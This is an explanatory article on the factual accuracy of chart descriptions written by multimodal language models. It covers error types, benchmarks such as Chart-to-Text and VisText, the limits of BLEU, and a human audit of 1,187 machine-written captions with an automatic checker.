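# How faithfully language models describe charts and quantitative figures

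## What a faithful chart description is and how errors are counted

A multimodal model is a language model that takes both images and text as input. People use these models to write chart descriptions for figure captions, report summaries, digests of research papers, and alt text, which is a description attached to an image so that a screen reader can read it aloud. Many people who read a chart description never look at the chart, and a blind reader may be unable to. These readers rely on the description alone, so a wrong number in it goes uncorrected.

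A description is faithful when it agrees with what the chart shows. Researchers call a statement a hallucination if the chart contradicts it or does not support it. Published studies differ in what they check statements against and in how they add up errors, so two error rates for the same model can differ widely even when both are correct.

### One chart and five errors

Take an invented bar chart of yearly visits to a town's two libraries. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 100 thousand visits, with a gridline at each end, and the bars carry no printed numbers. The designer drew it from this table, the underlying data:

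| Visits (thousands) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North library | 64 | 62 | 58 | 55 |
| South library | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 |

Suppose a model returns this description: "North had 60,000 visits in 2025. The lowest figure on the chart, 30,000, belongs to North in 2022. Visits to North grew over the four years. Visits to South surged, because it extended its opening hours."

The 60,000 is a value error, a wrong number taken from the chart, because the bar stands at 55,000. The second sentence has the right number and year but the wrong library, which is a label error. "Grew" is a trend error because visits to North fell. A comparison stated the wrong way round, such as "South had more visits than North", is also a trend error. "Surged" is a magnitude error because South did gain visits, but only 3,000 on a base of 30,000. The chart doesn't show opening hours. South may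 well have extended them, but the chart doesn't support saying so, or saying that this brought people in.

These categories follow a typology that Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built for marking up machine-written captions in *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*. The categories can overlap, so counts of each error type are less certain than the count of errors overall. One of the paper's examples of a label error, for a chart of voter turnout, is "Asians have the highest turnout rates across the years", which is also a wrong comparison between groups. A misread number can also lead to another kind of error. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026) separates direct wrong readings, such as reporting 40 where the mark lines up with 50, from indirect ones, where the model never states the number but draws a conclusion that only a misreading would explain.

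### Four levels of content

Some sentences are easier to check than others. Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, asked 120 people to describe charts, collected 2,147 sentences, and sorted them into four semantic levels by what each sentence conveys. For the library chart, a correct sentence at each of the first three levels and a typical one at the fourth might run:

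- L1, chart construction: "A bar chart plots yearly visits to two libraries on an axis from 0 to 100 thousand."
- L2, statistics: "North's highest count was 64,000, in 2022."
- L3, visible patterns: "North declines year after year while South stays almost flat."
- L4, outside context or explanation: "North lost visitors because the bus route past it closed."

Software can compute L1 and L2 sentences from a chart's specification and data, without the image. L3 sentences require perceiving a pattern and choosing a word for it. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether a 10% rise over three years is "almost flat", and that disagreement would affect any count of magnitude errors.

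Readers need sources other than the chart to check an L4 statement. One chart that Lundgard and Satyanarayan used shows technology share prices dropping steeply in 2008 and 2009, and one description gave the financial crisis as the cause. The chart shows the drop but can't confirm the cause, because the same lines would fit any other cause equally well. How easily a reader accepts the explanation depends on what that reader already knows.

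So an L4 sentence can be true and still count as an error. Huang and colleagues mark any information absent from the chart as an "out-of-context" error, so the bus-route sentence would lose marks under their scheme. It could earn marks in *ChartFI*, a benchmark of complex research charts, where Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026) give credit for plausible explanations grounded in the field, on a scale separate from their faithfulness score. In *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, Eliza and Rahman (2026) asked the models to tag each of their own claims as direct, derived or speculative.

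### True to what?

There are three standards that a statement about a chart can meet, and it can meet one while failing another.

A description can be true to the visible marks. "North had about 55,000 visits in 2025" matches the height of the bar. A description can also be true to the underlying data, which the marks only approximate. If the library recorded 54,617 visits, a reader could not recover that figure from the chart. This gap is usually small, but an axis that starts at 50 instead of 0 would widen it considerably by exaggerating North's fall. Finally, a description can be true of the world. If the door counter was broken for a month, the bar, the table and the description would be wrong even though they agree with each other.

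The turnout chart in Huang and colleagues' paper is a real example of this last gap. It comes from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, and according to its small print, the figures are the share of eligible voters who *say* they voted. A caption that reports them as the share who voted matches the lines on the chart exactly, but it makes a claim about behaviour based on what people told a survey.

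Researchers' answer keys show which standard they apply, and sometimes they apply two. He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, built a test of 3,600 charts. For the 2,856 synthetic charts, they took the correct values from the code or data files used to draw them, so the test measures agreement with the underlying data. They had no such files for the 744 real charts, so they marked points on the images with a digitising tool, and this part of the test measures agreement with what was drawn. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as alignment with the underlying data, but when they tested their scoring method, two of them judged the sample descriptions by looking at the chart images. The difference between the two standards hardly matters for honestly drawn charts. None of these answer keys tests whether the underlying data were correct.

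### How a model takes in a chart

A model that receives only an image has no access to the table. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the usual first steps. The visual encoder cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. It then mixes information between patches so that each vector also reflects its surroundings. An adapter converts the resulting vectors, called visual tokens, into the form that the language model uses. The language model then writes its answer one piece at a time. Each piece depends on the image, the prompt and the words already written, so an early misreading can affect everything after it.

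Each patch is 28 by 28 pixels for Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, and OpenAI gives 32 by 32 for many of its own models. Both companies also shrink images that exceed a model's limits. For example, a recent Claude model receives a screenshot of 3840 by 2160 pixels at 2576 by 1449.

Now put the library chart on a pixel grid, with rows numbered downwards from the top. The gridline for 0 lies at row 400 and the gridline for 100 at row 200. The top of North's 2025 bar is at row 290. Its value is the bar's share of the distance between the gridlines:

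100 × (400 − 290) / (400 − 200) = 55

Each pixel represents half a unit. Reading row 280 instead of row 290 gives 60, the wrong value in the sample description. If the image is divided into 28-pixel patches from the top, both rows fall in the same patch, so the vector for that patch must preserve the 10-pixel difference for the model to tell the right value from the wrong one.

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) tested two small open models, whose visual tokens each covered 28 by 28 pixels, by asking for the exact whole-number value of a named bar. The models were right on about 97% of 5,932 questions. The charts were very clean, with a zero baseline, no decoration and an axis that never went above 60. When the researchers changed only the axis scale, one model got both the original and the altered chart right in 72% of pairs and the other in 85%, compared with about 95%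 when they changed the height of the bar. To read a bar, a model has to match the series to the legend, find the category on the horizontal axis, locate the top of the bar, and convert that height to a value using the vertical axis. The last step seems to be the most error-prone.

A printed number removes most of that work. If "55" is printed above the bar, the model only has to recognise and copy two digits, not measure the bar. *ChartAgent* (Kaur, Srishankar and colleagues, 2025) calls charts with such numbers annotated and charts without them unannotated. To measure the difference, He and colleagues drew 50 charts twice, once with printed values and once without, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model of 2025, for the full table. The values were off by 1.3% on average with labels and by 7.2% without. In a separate trial, the same model got the rows, columns and headers right for 194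 of 200 charts, so it was better at identifying what the charts were about than at reading the amounts. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap, but they still have to measure unlabelled charts.

To find where chart-reading errors arise, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, examined the internal states of three open models as they read simple scatter plots. Even when a model gave the wrong coordinates for a point, a simple classifier could recover the right ones from the visual encoder, so the error arose in the hand-off to the language model. Tartaglini and colleagues caution that finding information in a model's internal states does not prove that the model uses it.

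Printed labels bring their own risk, because the model can attach a number to the wrong mark. Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu (2026), in *TerraArt*, tested this with contour plots, in which each line joins points of equal value. They kept the lines and printed values the same and changed only which value was nearest to the point in question. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 98.6% of questions correctly when the correct label was nearest, but 58.6% when the neighbouring line's label was nearest. Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 99% to 75% and Claude Opus 5.5 from 96% to 48%. Two of the researchers answered a sample of the same kinds of question and got 107 of 108 right, so the plots were readable. Most of the models had transcribed the numbers well enough but matched them to the wrong line. Accuracy dropped in the same way for all seven open models that the researchers tested on scatter plots with printed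 group names. They did not test bar charts, but on a crowded one I would expect the equivalent mistake to be a label error, in which the model gives a correct number to the wrong bar.

### Counting the errors

The sentence "North had 64,000 visits in 2022 and 60,000 in 2025" makes two claims, one of which is wrong. The error rate is 50% per claim and 100% per sentence. If the sentence is the whole description, the error rate per description is also 100%.

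The units drift further apart as descriptions get longer. Suppose each claim is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A single claim is then right with probability 1 − p, and all n claims in a description are right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that gets each claim right 95% of the time (p = 0.05) would make at least one error in 64% of descriptions with 20 claims (n = 20). For 90% of descriptions of that length to be free of errors, p would have to fall to about 0.5%.

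Wang and colleagues score faithfulness as one minus the share of claims that are wrong. GPT-5.4 scored 0.95, which means about one claim in twenty was wrong. The researchers found 938 points to verify in the 16 descriptions they used to test their scoring, or about 59 per description. At a 5% error rate, a description of that length would contain three wrong claims on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 5%.

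Treating errors as independent is a simplification. Huang and colleagues found factual errors in 2,762 of 5,323 sentences (52%) and in 974 of the 1,187 captions that contained those sentences (82%). The captions averaged about four and a half sentences, and if errors were independent, roughly 96% of captions of that length would have contained at least one. The actual share is lower partly because captions vary in length and partly, most likely, because a weak model or a difficult chart produces several errors in the same caption, while other captions have none. The formula shows roughly how fast risk grows with length, but it tends to overstate the share of descriptions that contain errors.

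Counting errors also requires a rule for how far off a number can be. Kaur and colleagues accept answers within 5% of the true value, a common rule, which for North's 55 means anything from 52.25 to 57.75. Eliza and Rahman accept a number within 2% of a reference value, or within 0.5 if that is larger, so their range is 53.9 to 56.1. A reading of 57 is therefore correct under the first rule but not the second. Eliza and Rahman's automated check also compares only numbers, and they warn that a match does not verify the category or the relationship. The check would miss the label error in the library description, because 30 is in the table as the value for South.

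None of these counts measures what a description leaves out. "Visits to South rose every year" is true by every standard above, but if it is the whole description, a reader will probably conclude that the town's libraries are gaining visitors, when total visits fell from 94,000 to 88,000. Deleting sentences can only lower the number of errors, and Huang and colleagues point out that an empty caption would have an error rate of zero. Wang and colleagues therefore score coverage separately, by matching the points in a description against those in a reference description. GPT-5.4 scored 0.95 for faithfulness but 0.34 for coverage. A description can omit much of a reference text without misleading readers, so the low coverage score does not show that the omissions were misleading. That depends on what a reader would conclude from the description, which a matching score does not measure.

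Much of the evidence on chart reading comes from chart question answering, in which the model answers a specific question instead of describing the chart freely. Answers are easy to score because each one makes a single claim, set by the question, that is either right or wrong. But the scores can overstate how well a model reads charts. *In-Depth and In-Breadth* (2025) reports that most images in ChartQA, a widely used test of this kind, have their values printed on them, so a high score there may largely reflect reading text. Accuracy on questions also does not convert into an error rate for descriptions, because a model writing freely chooses which claims to make. It can leave out the bars it would misread, which lowers its error rate but makes the description less complete. It can also offer a cause for the trend, which no question asked for.

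## The first chart-to-text benchmarks, 2020 to 2023

To train a neural network to describe charts, researchers needed thousands of charts that people had already described. Obeid and Hoque (2020), in *Chart-to-Text*, collected 8,305 bar and line charts from Statista, a company that publishes market and opinion data. Each chart came with its data table and a human-written summary. Kantharaj, Leong and colleagues (2022) built a larger dataset, also called *Chart-to-Text*, with 34,811 charts from Statista and 9,285 from the Pew Research Center.

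The models that researchers trained on these charts are long out of date, and their error rates don't indicate how accurate current models are. The datasets stayed in use longer, and *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* (2024) still tested multimodal models on 6,615 of the charts.

### Where the descriptions came from

Kantharaj and colleagues took the opening text on each Statista page as the chart's summary. Pew's articles were harder to use because they often contain several charts without indicating which chart each paragraph describes. Software picked out nearby paragraphs that shared words and numbers with a chart, and crowd workers judged the doubtful ones.

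The people who wrote these texts were free to add whatever their readers might find interesting. One of Obeid and Hoque's charts shows how many Facebook fans each American football team has. Its Statista summary adds that the New England Patriots have won the Super Bowl six times and lead on Twitter, neither of which is on the chart. Such additions were common. In *Faithful Chart Summarization with ChaTS-Pi* (Krichene, Piccinno and colleagues, 2024), human raters checked the Statista summaries of 60 charts and found that the chart did not support 40% of the sentences. A model trained on such summaries learns to add its own facts from outside the chart.

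Tang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2023) commissioned new descriptions for *VisText*, a dataset of 12,441 pairs of charts and captions. They plotted Statista tables from Chart-to-Text as bar, line and area charts in varied styles. Software generated the L1 sentences from templates. Crowd workers wrote the L2 and L3 sentences, with instructions not to use background knowledge. In a sample of 230 of the crowd workers' captions, 56% of statements described visible patterns (L3). Kantharaj and colleagues found that such sentences made up 9% of the Statista portion of Chart-to-Text and 30% of the Pew portion.

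### What the models received

Kantharaj and colleagues set two tasks. The model works from the data table in the first and from the chart image in the second, as it would have to with most charts online. Only 143 of the Pew charts had a table, so only the second task was practical for Pew.

Few of the early systems worked directly from the chart image. One that did, an image captioner, wrote fluent sentences but missed most of the relevant data. The more successful systems ran text-recognition software over the image, then passed the words and numbers it found to a language model such as T5. This method loses the connection between a number and its bar. On a chart of social networks, the software could read "380.09" without recording that the figure belonged to Instagram. It also finds no values on a chart without printed numbers. Kantharaj and colleagues also tried rebuilding the chart's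 full data table from the image, and their extraction software scored 77% on a measure of how close the recovered values were to the true ones.

VisText added a third kind of input, the scene graph, a text list of the elements in a drawing and their positions. For the library chart, it would give the pixel rows of the bars and gridlines. A model that reads this list doesn't have to find a bar, but it still has to convert its height into a number of visits. Tang and colleagues' models did about as well with scene graphs as with data tables, but far worse with the image alone, probably because their visual components had learned from photographs.

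### How BLEU scores a description

All three teams scored their models mainly with reference-based metrics, which compare a generated description with the human-written one. The best known is BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation. It counts shared word sequences. For each length n from one to four words, p_n is the share of the description's n-word sequences that also appear in the reference. The score combines the four shares:

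BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 unless the description is shorter than the reference. An exact copy of the reference scores 1, or 100 in papers that use a percentage scale.

Nothing in the formula refers to the chart. Suppose the reference for the library chart is "North led South in all four years shown", and two models return opposite claims. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the counts are:

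| Description | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In all four years shown, North outperforms South | 7/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 0.56 |
| In all four years shown, South outperforms North | 7/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 0.56 |

The first description is true and the second contains a trend error, but they score the same. If the reference had been "In all four years shown, South trailed North", which is also true, the false description would have scored 0.71 and the true one still 0.56, because the false one shares the sequence "shown, South" with the reference.

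A wrong number lowers a BLEU score very little. One 40-word reference summary from Kantharaj and colleagues puts Singapore's 2019 imports of machinery and equipment at 236.8 billion Singapore dollars. A copy that changes only this figure, to 286.8, is wrong by 50 billion dollars but still scores 0.93, because it fails to match only one of the 40 single words, two of 39 pairs, three of 38 triples and four of 37 four-word sequences. Their T5 model described the same chart in its own words with every figure correct, and its description scores 0.22 by the same calculation.

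Other word-overlap metrics have the same problem. ROUGE, which Tang and colleagues also reported, measures how much of the reference appears in the description. Its single-word version ignores word order, so it scores "North outperforms South" and "South outperforms North" the same.

### What people found in the same descriptions

Obeid and Hoque compared their model with an earlier one that they retrained on the same charts. Their model's BLEU score was slightly higher, at 18.5 out of 100 compared with 17.1. Crowd workers then checked each sentence in the descriptions of 40 charts and judged that the chart supported 51% of the new model's sentences but only 23% of the older model's. They rated 26% of the new model's sentences as unsupported and 16% as partly supported.

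Obeid and Hoque trained their model to write placeholders, such as "the value in row 1, column 3", which software then filled in from the table. The older model wrote numbers directly, and sometimes it wrote ones it had memorised. Given the chart of Facebook fans, it reported that the Dallas Cowboys had won 57.3% of their regular-season games. The placeholder model could still get facts wrong by pointing to the wrong cell.

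Kantharaj and colleagues found a similar gap. On Statista charts, T5 scored 37.0 with the data table and 35.3 with text recognition. Four annotators compared the two versions on 150 charts and judged the table version more factually correct in 55% of cases and the text-recognition version in 12%, with the rest ties. These pairwise comparisons don't show what share of statements were false. The annotators also judged the human-written summaries more factually correct than the table version in 30% of comparisons and less correct in 13%, and called the rest ties.

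VisText separated captions by semantic level, which exposed another weakness of BLEU. The scene-graph model scored 0.43 on L1 captions and 0.07 on L2 and L3 captions. Some of that drop is unrelated to accuracy, because L1 captions use template sentences that are easy to imitate, while two people rarely describe a trend in the same words. Because of this gap, the model's combined score of 0.32 mostly reflects how well it reproduced titles and axis labels.

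To find out what was wrong with the rest, Tang and colleagues read 176 of this model's captions and split them into 375 L2 and L3 statements. They judged only about half of the model's statements accurate. In the terms used here, they found:

| Error | Statements | Share of 375 |
|---|---|---|
| Label error | 86 | 23% |
| Trend error | 32 | 9% |
| Value error | 12 | 3% |
| Magnitude error | 4 | 1% |
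| Repeated statement | 117 | 31% |

A repeated statement may be true. In a typical label error, the model identified the highest value on a bar chart but assigned it to the second-highest bar. In one trend error, the model wrote that Americans ate more sweet corn in 2019 than in 2000, although the chart showed a decrease.

The small number of value errors is only weak evidence that the model reported values accurately. Tang and colleagues counted a statement as a label error whenever it could have been either a label error or a value error, and many captions described a general trend without giving a number. The model had also received exact coordinates as text, so the result can't show how often a model would misread a bar from the image. Huang and colleagues later studied that question using charts from VisText and Pew.

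### Checking sentences against the chart

A description can also be compared with the chart's data instead of with another description. Krichene and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a critic that does this in two steps. A model called DePlot first converts the chart image into a table. PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, then takes the table and one sentence at a time, reasons about whether the table supports the sentence, and answers true or false. It judges each sentence eight times, and the critic accepts the sentence if the average reaches 0.75. Because the critic uses no reference description, it can accept both "North outperforms South" and "South trailed North", and it should reject "South outperforms North".

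Ten of the team's colleagues rated sentences for the same 60 charts without knowing where each summary came from. The critic agreed with them on 82% of the sentences in the human-written summaries. Accepting every sentence would have given 60% agreement, since 60% of the sentences were supported. For summaries by PaLM 2, the figures were 81% and 75%, a much smaller gain. The published figures imply that the critic rejected about two thirds of the unsupported sentences in the human summaries but only about half of those in PaLM 2's. PaLM 2 was evaluating its own output in the second case, which may be part of the reason.

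The critic still agreed with the raters more closely than BLEU did. For whole summaries by PaLM 2, the critic's verdicts had a correlation of 0.41 with the raters', where 1 would be perfect agreement. BLEU's correlation was 0.15, weak enough that it could be chance, even though Krichene and colleagues chose the cut-off that suited BLEU best.

They also used the critic to improve descriptions. Their full system, ChaTS-Pi, has a model write ten summaries, deletes the sentences that the critic rejects, and returns the summary that kept the largest share of its sentences. According to the raters, the charts supported 75% of sentences in PaLM 2's ordinary summaries and 93% in ChaTS-Pi's. But the share of sentences with important information fell from 69% to 57%. The critic tended to favour simple sentences, and the more informative ones often combined several figures.

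The critic's weak point is the table it gets from DePlot. If DePlot reads North's 55 as 60, the critic will reject the correct "55,000 visits" and accept the wrong "60,000", and the score won't reveal the mistake. On Statista charts, this did little harm, since the critic's performance hardly changed when Krichene and colleagues replaced DePlot's tables with the original data. They also found that DePlot's rounded values sometimes suited the raters better than the original values, which could be more precise than anyone could read from the chart.

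However, DePlot had been trained on very similar charts. Krichene and colleagues also tried five charts in other languages, where extraction was less reliable. On an Arabic chart, DePlot put the information in the wrong order, and the summary was wrong. A Portuguese chart showed what share of recent mothers at each level of education had received at least three doses of an antimalarial drug. DePlot missed the subtitle that explained this, and the summary reported that 26% of women had a secondary or higher education. On the chart, 26% was the share of women with that education who had received the doses. A critic that relied on the same table could not have detected the error.

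### What the datasets left out

Most of the charts were simple. In the larger Chart-to-Text, 80% of the Statista charts had a two-column table, and VisText had only charts with a single data series. Pew's charts were more varied, but the "complex" ones were usually grouped bar charts or charts with several lines. The larger Chart-to-Text had 68 scatter plots among its 44,096 charts. Its counts of chart types have no category for figures with several panels, which are common in research papers. Krichene and colleagues ran their system on figures from scientific papers, but only those without sub-figures.

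L4 claims went largely untested too. VisText excluded them by design. In the Chart-to-Text summaries, about one sentence in eight or nine gave outside context. But Kantharaj and colleagues asked raters only whether the chart supported a statement, so even a sound explanation would fail. Krichene and colleagues let raters accept general knowledge, such as definitions, if they knew it to be correct, so the same sentence might pass with one rater and fail with another. ChartFI scored explanations separately, but not until 2026.

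## An audit of 1,187 machine-written chart captions

In December 2023, Huang and colleagues published the first large study in which people counted factual errors in chart captions, covering 1,187 captions from six systems. They called the dataset CHOCOLATE, short for "Captions Have Often ChOsen Lies About The Evidence". Tang and colleagues had earlier checked 176 captions, all from one model.

All six systems have long been superseded. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-4V, made a factual error in 26% of its sentences. In 2026, Wang and colleagues found that about one in twenty of GPT-5.4's claims was wrong. The two tests used different charts and different units, so they don't measure the improvement exactly. The audit is still useful because people labelled every sentence, so it can show how errors spread through captions and how well software can find them.

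### Six systems and seven annotators

ChartT5, MatCha and UniChart were small models built for charts, and their training included captions from the two datasets the audit used. In a fourth system, DePlot turned the chart into a table and GPT-4 wrote a caption from the table. GPT-4V and Google's Bard were general multimodal models that worked from the image. Each system wrote captions for 100 charts from VisText and 100 from the Pew part of Chart-to-Text. Huang and colleagues discarded 13 invalid outputs, such as empty ones.

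Seven crowd workers labelled the captions. They had strong records on similar work and had passed two trial rounds, in which their labels had to match the researchers' closely. They marked each sentence for value, label, trend, magnitude and out-of-context errors, as well as grammatical errors and nonsense (incomplete or incoherent text). Nonsense counted as a factual error, but bad grammar did not.

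Huang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators' kappa was 0.63. About half the sentences contained an error, so two people guessing in that proportion would agree about 50% of the time, and a kappa of 0.63 means that two annotators agreed on roughly 82% of sentences. Huang and colleagues also report 91% agreement with the majority vote. Both figures would fit a panel of three that split two to one on about 28% of the sentences. The overall error count is probably sound, but the label on any one sentence is less certain.

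Value errors on charts without printed numbers were probably among the harder errors to judge, because the instructions described a value error as an incorrect number and gave no tolerance. For the library chart, an annotator who read North's 2025 bar as 55,000 would have had to decide alone whether "57,000" was wrong.

### Error rates by system

Overall, 52% of sentences and 82% of captions contained a factual error. The caption error rate for GPT-4V and Bard combined was 81.27%, but it was much higher for Bard (188 of 195 captions, or 96%) than for GPT-4V (133 of 200, or 67%).

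The table below gives the results for each system and dataset. The last column is the share of captions that would contain an error if errors occurred independently in each sentence.

| System | Charts | Sentences per caption | Sentences with an error | Captions with an error | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartT5 | VisText | 2.7 | 74% | 83% | 97% |
| ChartT5 | Pew | 1.3 | 92% | 93% | 97% |
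| MatCha | VisText | 1.7 | 61% | 67% | 81% |
| MatCha | Pew | 3.6 | 83% | 98% | over 99% |
| UniChart | VisText | 1.6 | 43% | 48% | 60% |
| UniChart | Pew | 2.9 | 79% | 97% | 99% |
| DePlot with GPT-4 | VisText | 4.6 | 51% | 90% | 96% |
| DePlot with GPT-4 | Pew | 5.5 | 45% | 83% | 96% |
| Bard | VisText | 8.6 | 70% | 99% | over 99% |
| Bard | Pew | 7.8 | 43% | 94% | 99% |
| GPT-4V | VisText | 5.7 | 37% | 83% | 93% |
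| GPT-4V | Pew | 7.8 | 18% | 50% | 79% |

Counting errors by caption instead of by sentence can reverse a ranking of systems. On VisText charts, GPT-4V got a smaller share of its sentences wrong than UniChart did, but far more of its captions contained an error. UniChart usually wrote only one or two sentences per caption, so it had fewer chances to make a mistake. Huang and colleagues therefore compared systems by sentence. Someone reading whole captions would still find errors more often with GPT-4V, but would also learn more about each chart.

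The audit did not include human-written captions, so it can't show how much worse the systems were than a human writer. Human captions are also not a perfect standard, as Krichene and colleagues found with Statista's summaries. Most of the charts were line or bar charts, and Huang and colleagues did not test whether different prompts would change the results.

### Errors cluster in some captions

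Errors appear in 82% of captions, well below the 96% or so expected if errors were independent. One possible reason is that the overall figures mix strong and weak systems. The last column of the table removes that effect by calculating the expected share separately for each system and dataset. These twelve expected shares average about 91%, so differences between systems and datasets account for roughly a third of the gap. The rest arises among captions by the same system on the same kind of chart, and the actual share is below the expected share in all twelve rows.

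Captions also vary in length, and short ones are more likely to be free of errors. But this variation can't explain the whole difference for GPT-4V on Pew charts. If errors occurred independently, about 21% of those captions would be error-free, but the annotators found that 50% were. Even if the captions had ranged evenly from 1 to 14 sentences, the predicted share would rise only to about 30%.

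GPT-4V's 143 wrong sentences on Pew charts were all in 50 captions, nearly three per caption. The other 50 captions had no errors. If the captions with errors were of average length, about 37% of their sentences were wrong. Some charts were probably harder to read than others, and a single misreading can produce several wrong sentences. For example, if a model swaps the two libraries in the legend, it will get both trends and every comparison wrong.

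Because errors tend to occur in the same captions, finding one is a reason to distrust the rest of the caption. Checking a single number against the chart therefore gives some evidence about the other sentences too, although a correct number doesn't guarantee that they are right.

### Which statements were wrong

Magnitude errors were rare in the audit, but mainly because the captions seldom described the size of a change. To correct for this, Huang and colleagues took 30 captions from each system on each dataset and counted how many sentences made each kind of statement and how many of those were wrong. For the two general models, they found:

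| Kind of statement | GPT-4V, VisText | GPT-4V, Pew | Bard, VisText | Bard, Pew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 17 of 42 (40%) | 10 of 122 (8%) | 47 of 69 (68%) | 40 of 105 (38%) |
| Label | 17 of 51 (33%) | 11 of 122 (9%) | 34 of 49 (69%) | 23 of 83 (28%) |
| Trend | 11 of 53 (21%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 14 of 32 (44%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Magnitude | 4 of 17 (24%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

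Across all six systems, 41% of value statements, 36% of label statements, 26% of trend statements and 27% of magnitude statements were wrong. Statements about the size of a change were therefore about as likely to be wrong as statements about its direction. However, the magnitude figure is based on only 60 sentences, and the counts for individual systems are too small to compare.

GPT-4V stated values in almost three times as many sentences about Pew charts as about VisText charts, but it made fewer value errors in total on the Pew charts.

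### Why the general models did better on Pew charts

Pew usually prints values on its charts. VisText charts are simpler, but most require the reader to work out values from the axis. GPT-4V and Bard made fewer errors on Pew charts, and the three small chart models made fewer on VisText. Huang and colleagues suggest that the general models were good at using printed numbers and that the small models were better at working out values from the axis.

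They illustrated this by drawing two bar charts from the same table of cancer cases by world region, one with printed values and one without. When the values were missing, GPT-4V gave vaguer figures and wrongly ranked Oceania fifth of the six regions. When they were printed, it correctly ranked Oceania second, at 518.5 cases per 100,000 people, behind North America at 545.9.

One pair of charts is weak evidence, but later experiments support the explanation. He and colleagues found the same advantage for printed values with a 2025 Google model. *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) mapped which parts of a bar chart influenced the answers of two open models, InternVL2 and Phi-3.5. In one example, the models had to read a company's total assets in 2010 from a chart. Both focused on the right areas whether or not the values were printed, but without printed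 values they gave the wrong amount because they failed to match the bar to the axis.

Almost all the systems wrote more nonsense on Pew charts, and the small models also added more information from outside the chart. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the charts' more complicated structure. The uncertain match between Pew's paragraphs and charts in the training data may also have contributed.

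GPT-4V got 8% of its value statements and 9% of its label statements wrong on Pew charts, even though the values were printed. Kawakatsu and colleagues showed that models from 2026 can still read a number correctly but attach it to the wrong mark. Doubling the image size did not solve the problem in any of the seven open models where they had found a significant effect, so the cause is not simply that the labels are too small to read.

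### ChartVE, an automatic checker

Checking 5,323 sentences by hand is slow, and Huang and colleagues needed a faster way to score captions, partly to test their correction method, C2TFEC. They had no reference captions for the dataset, so they trained ChartVE, a checker that estimates whether a chart supports a given sentence.

The training required many true and false sentences. For the true ones, Huang and colleagues took question-answer pairs from two chart datasets, ChartQA and PlotQA, and used a language model to turn them into statements. For example, "How many visits did North have in 2024?" with the answer "58,000" would become "North had 58,000 visits in 2024". They also took single sentences from the captions in VisText and Chart-to-Text.

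They then made false sentences in four ways, shown here with the library chart:

- Swapping a number for another in the same column of the table gives "North had 32,000 visits in 2024", which is South's figure.
- Swapping a name in the same way gives "South had 58,000 visits in 2024".
- Replacing a trend word with its opposite turns "Visits to North fell" into "Visits to North rose".
- Pairing the library chart with a sentence about another chart produces an out-of-context error.

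This produced about 595,000 examples, which they divided into training, development and test sets. They used the training set to fine-tune UniChart to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the image supports a sentence. Before it answers, the model assigns a raw score to each word, written here as l_yes and l_no. ChartVE converts the two into a number between 0 and 1:

s = e^(l_yes) / (e^(l_yes) + e^(l_no))

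For example, if "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 0, s is 0.88. A caption's score is the lowest score among its sentences, because one false sentence makes the whole caption unfaithful. A caption whose sentences score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 therefore scores 0.20.

It also penalises long captions. Suppose the checker mistakenly gives a low score to one true sentence in ten, independently of the others. A correct eight-sentence caption would then avoid a low score only 43% of the time. The captions by GPT-4V and Bard averaged 7.5 sentences.

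The training examples had weaknesses too. None of the false sentences contained a magnitude error, such as "surged" for a slight rise. Many of the swapped numbers were probably far from the truth, like 32,000 for 58,000, so they offered little training on near misses such as 60,000 for 55,000. Some of the "true" sentences were doubtful because Chart-to-Text includes claims that its charts don't support. Similar faults in datasets of real charts led other researchers to build *ChartCap*, a collection of 565,000 chart images with captions meant to leave out such claims.

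### How well the checkers matched human judgement

Huang and colleagues compared ChartVE and several other checkers with the annotators using Kendall's tau. This statistic looks at pairs of captions and asks whether the checker ranks them in the same order as people do. It is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for no relationship and −1 for a reversed order. A leaderboard that Huang and colleagues later published added newer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro:

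| Checker | Captions by GPT-4V and Bard | Captions by DePlot with GPT-4 | Captions by the small chart models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartVE | 0.178 | 0.091 | 0.215 |
| GPT-4V | 0.157 | 0.205 | 0.215 |
| Bard | −0.014 | 0.105 | 0.291 |
| DePlot with GPT-4 | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.109 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| GPT-4o | 0.250 | 0.244 | 0.305 |

Of the original checkers, ChartVE correlated best with the annotators on captions by GPT-4V and Bard, but its tau of 0.178 is weak. Leaving ties aside, ChartVE and the annotators put about 59% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Tau is hard to interpret when people judge captions only as right or wrong, because many pairs are then tied and even a perfect checker may not reach 1. Krichene and colleagues avoided a similar problem by converting each metric's scores into yes-or-no verdicts.

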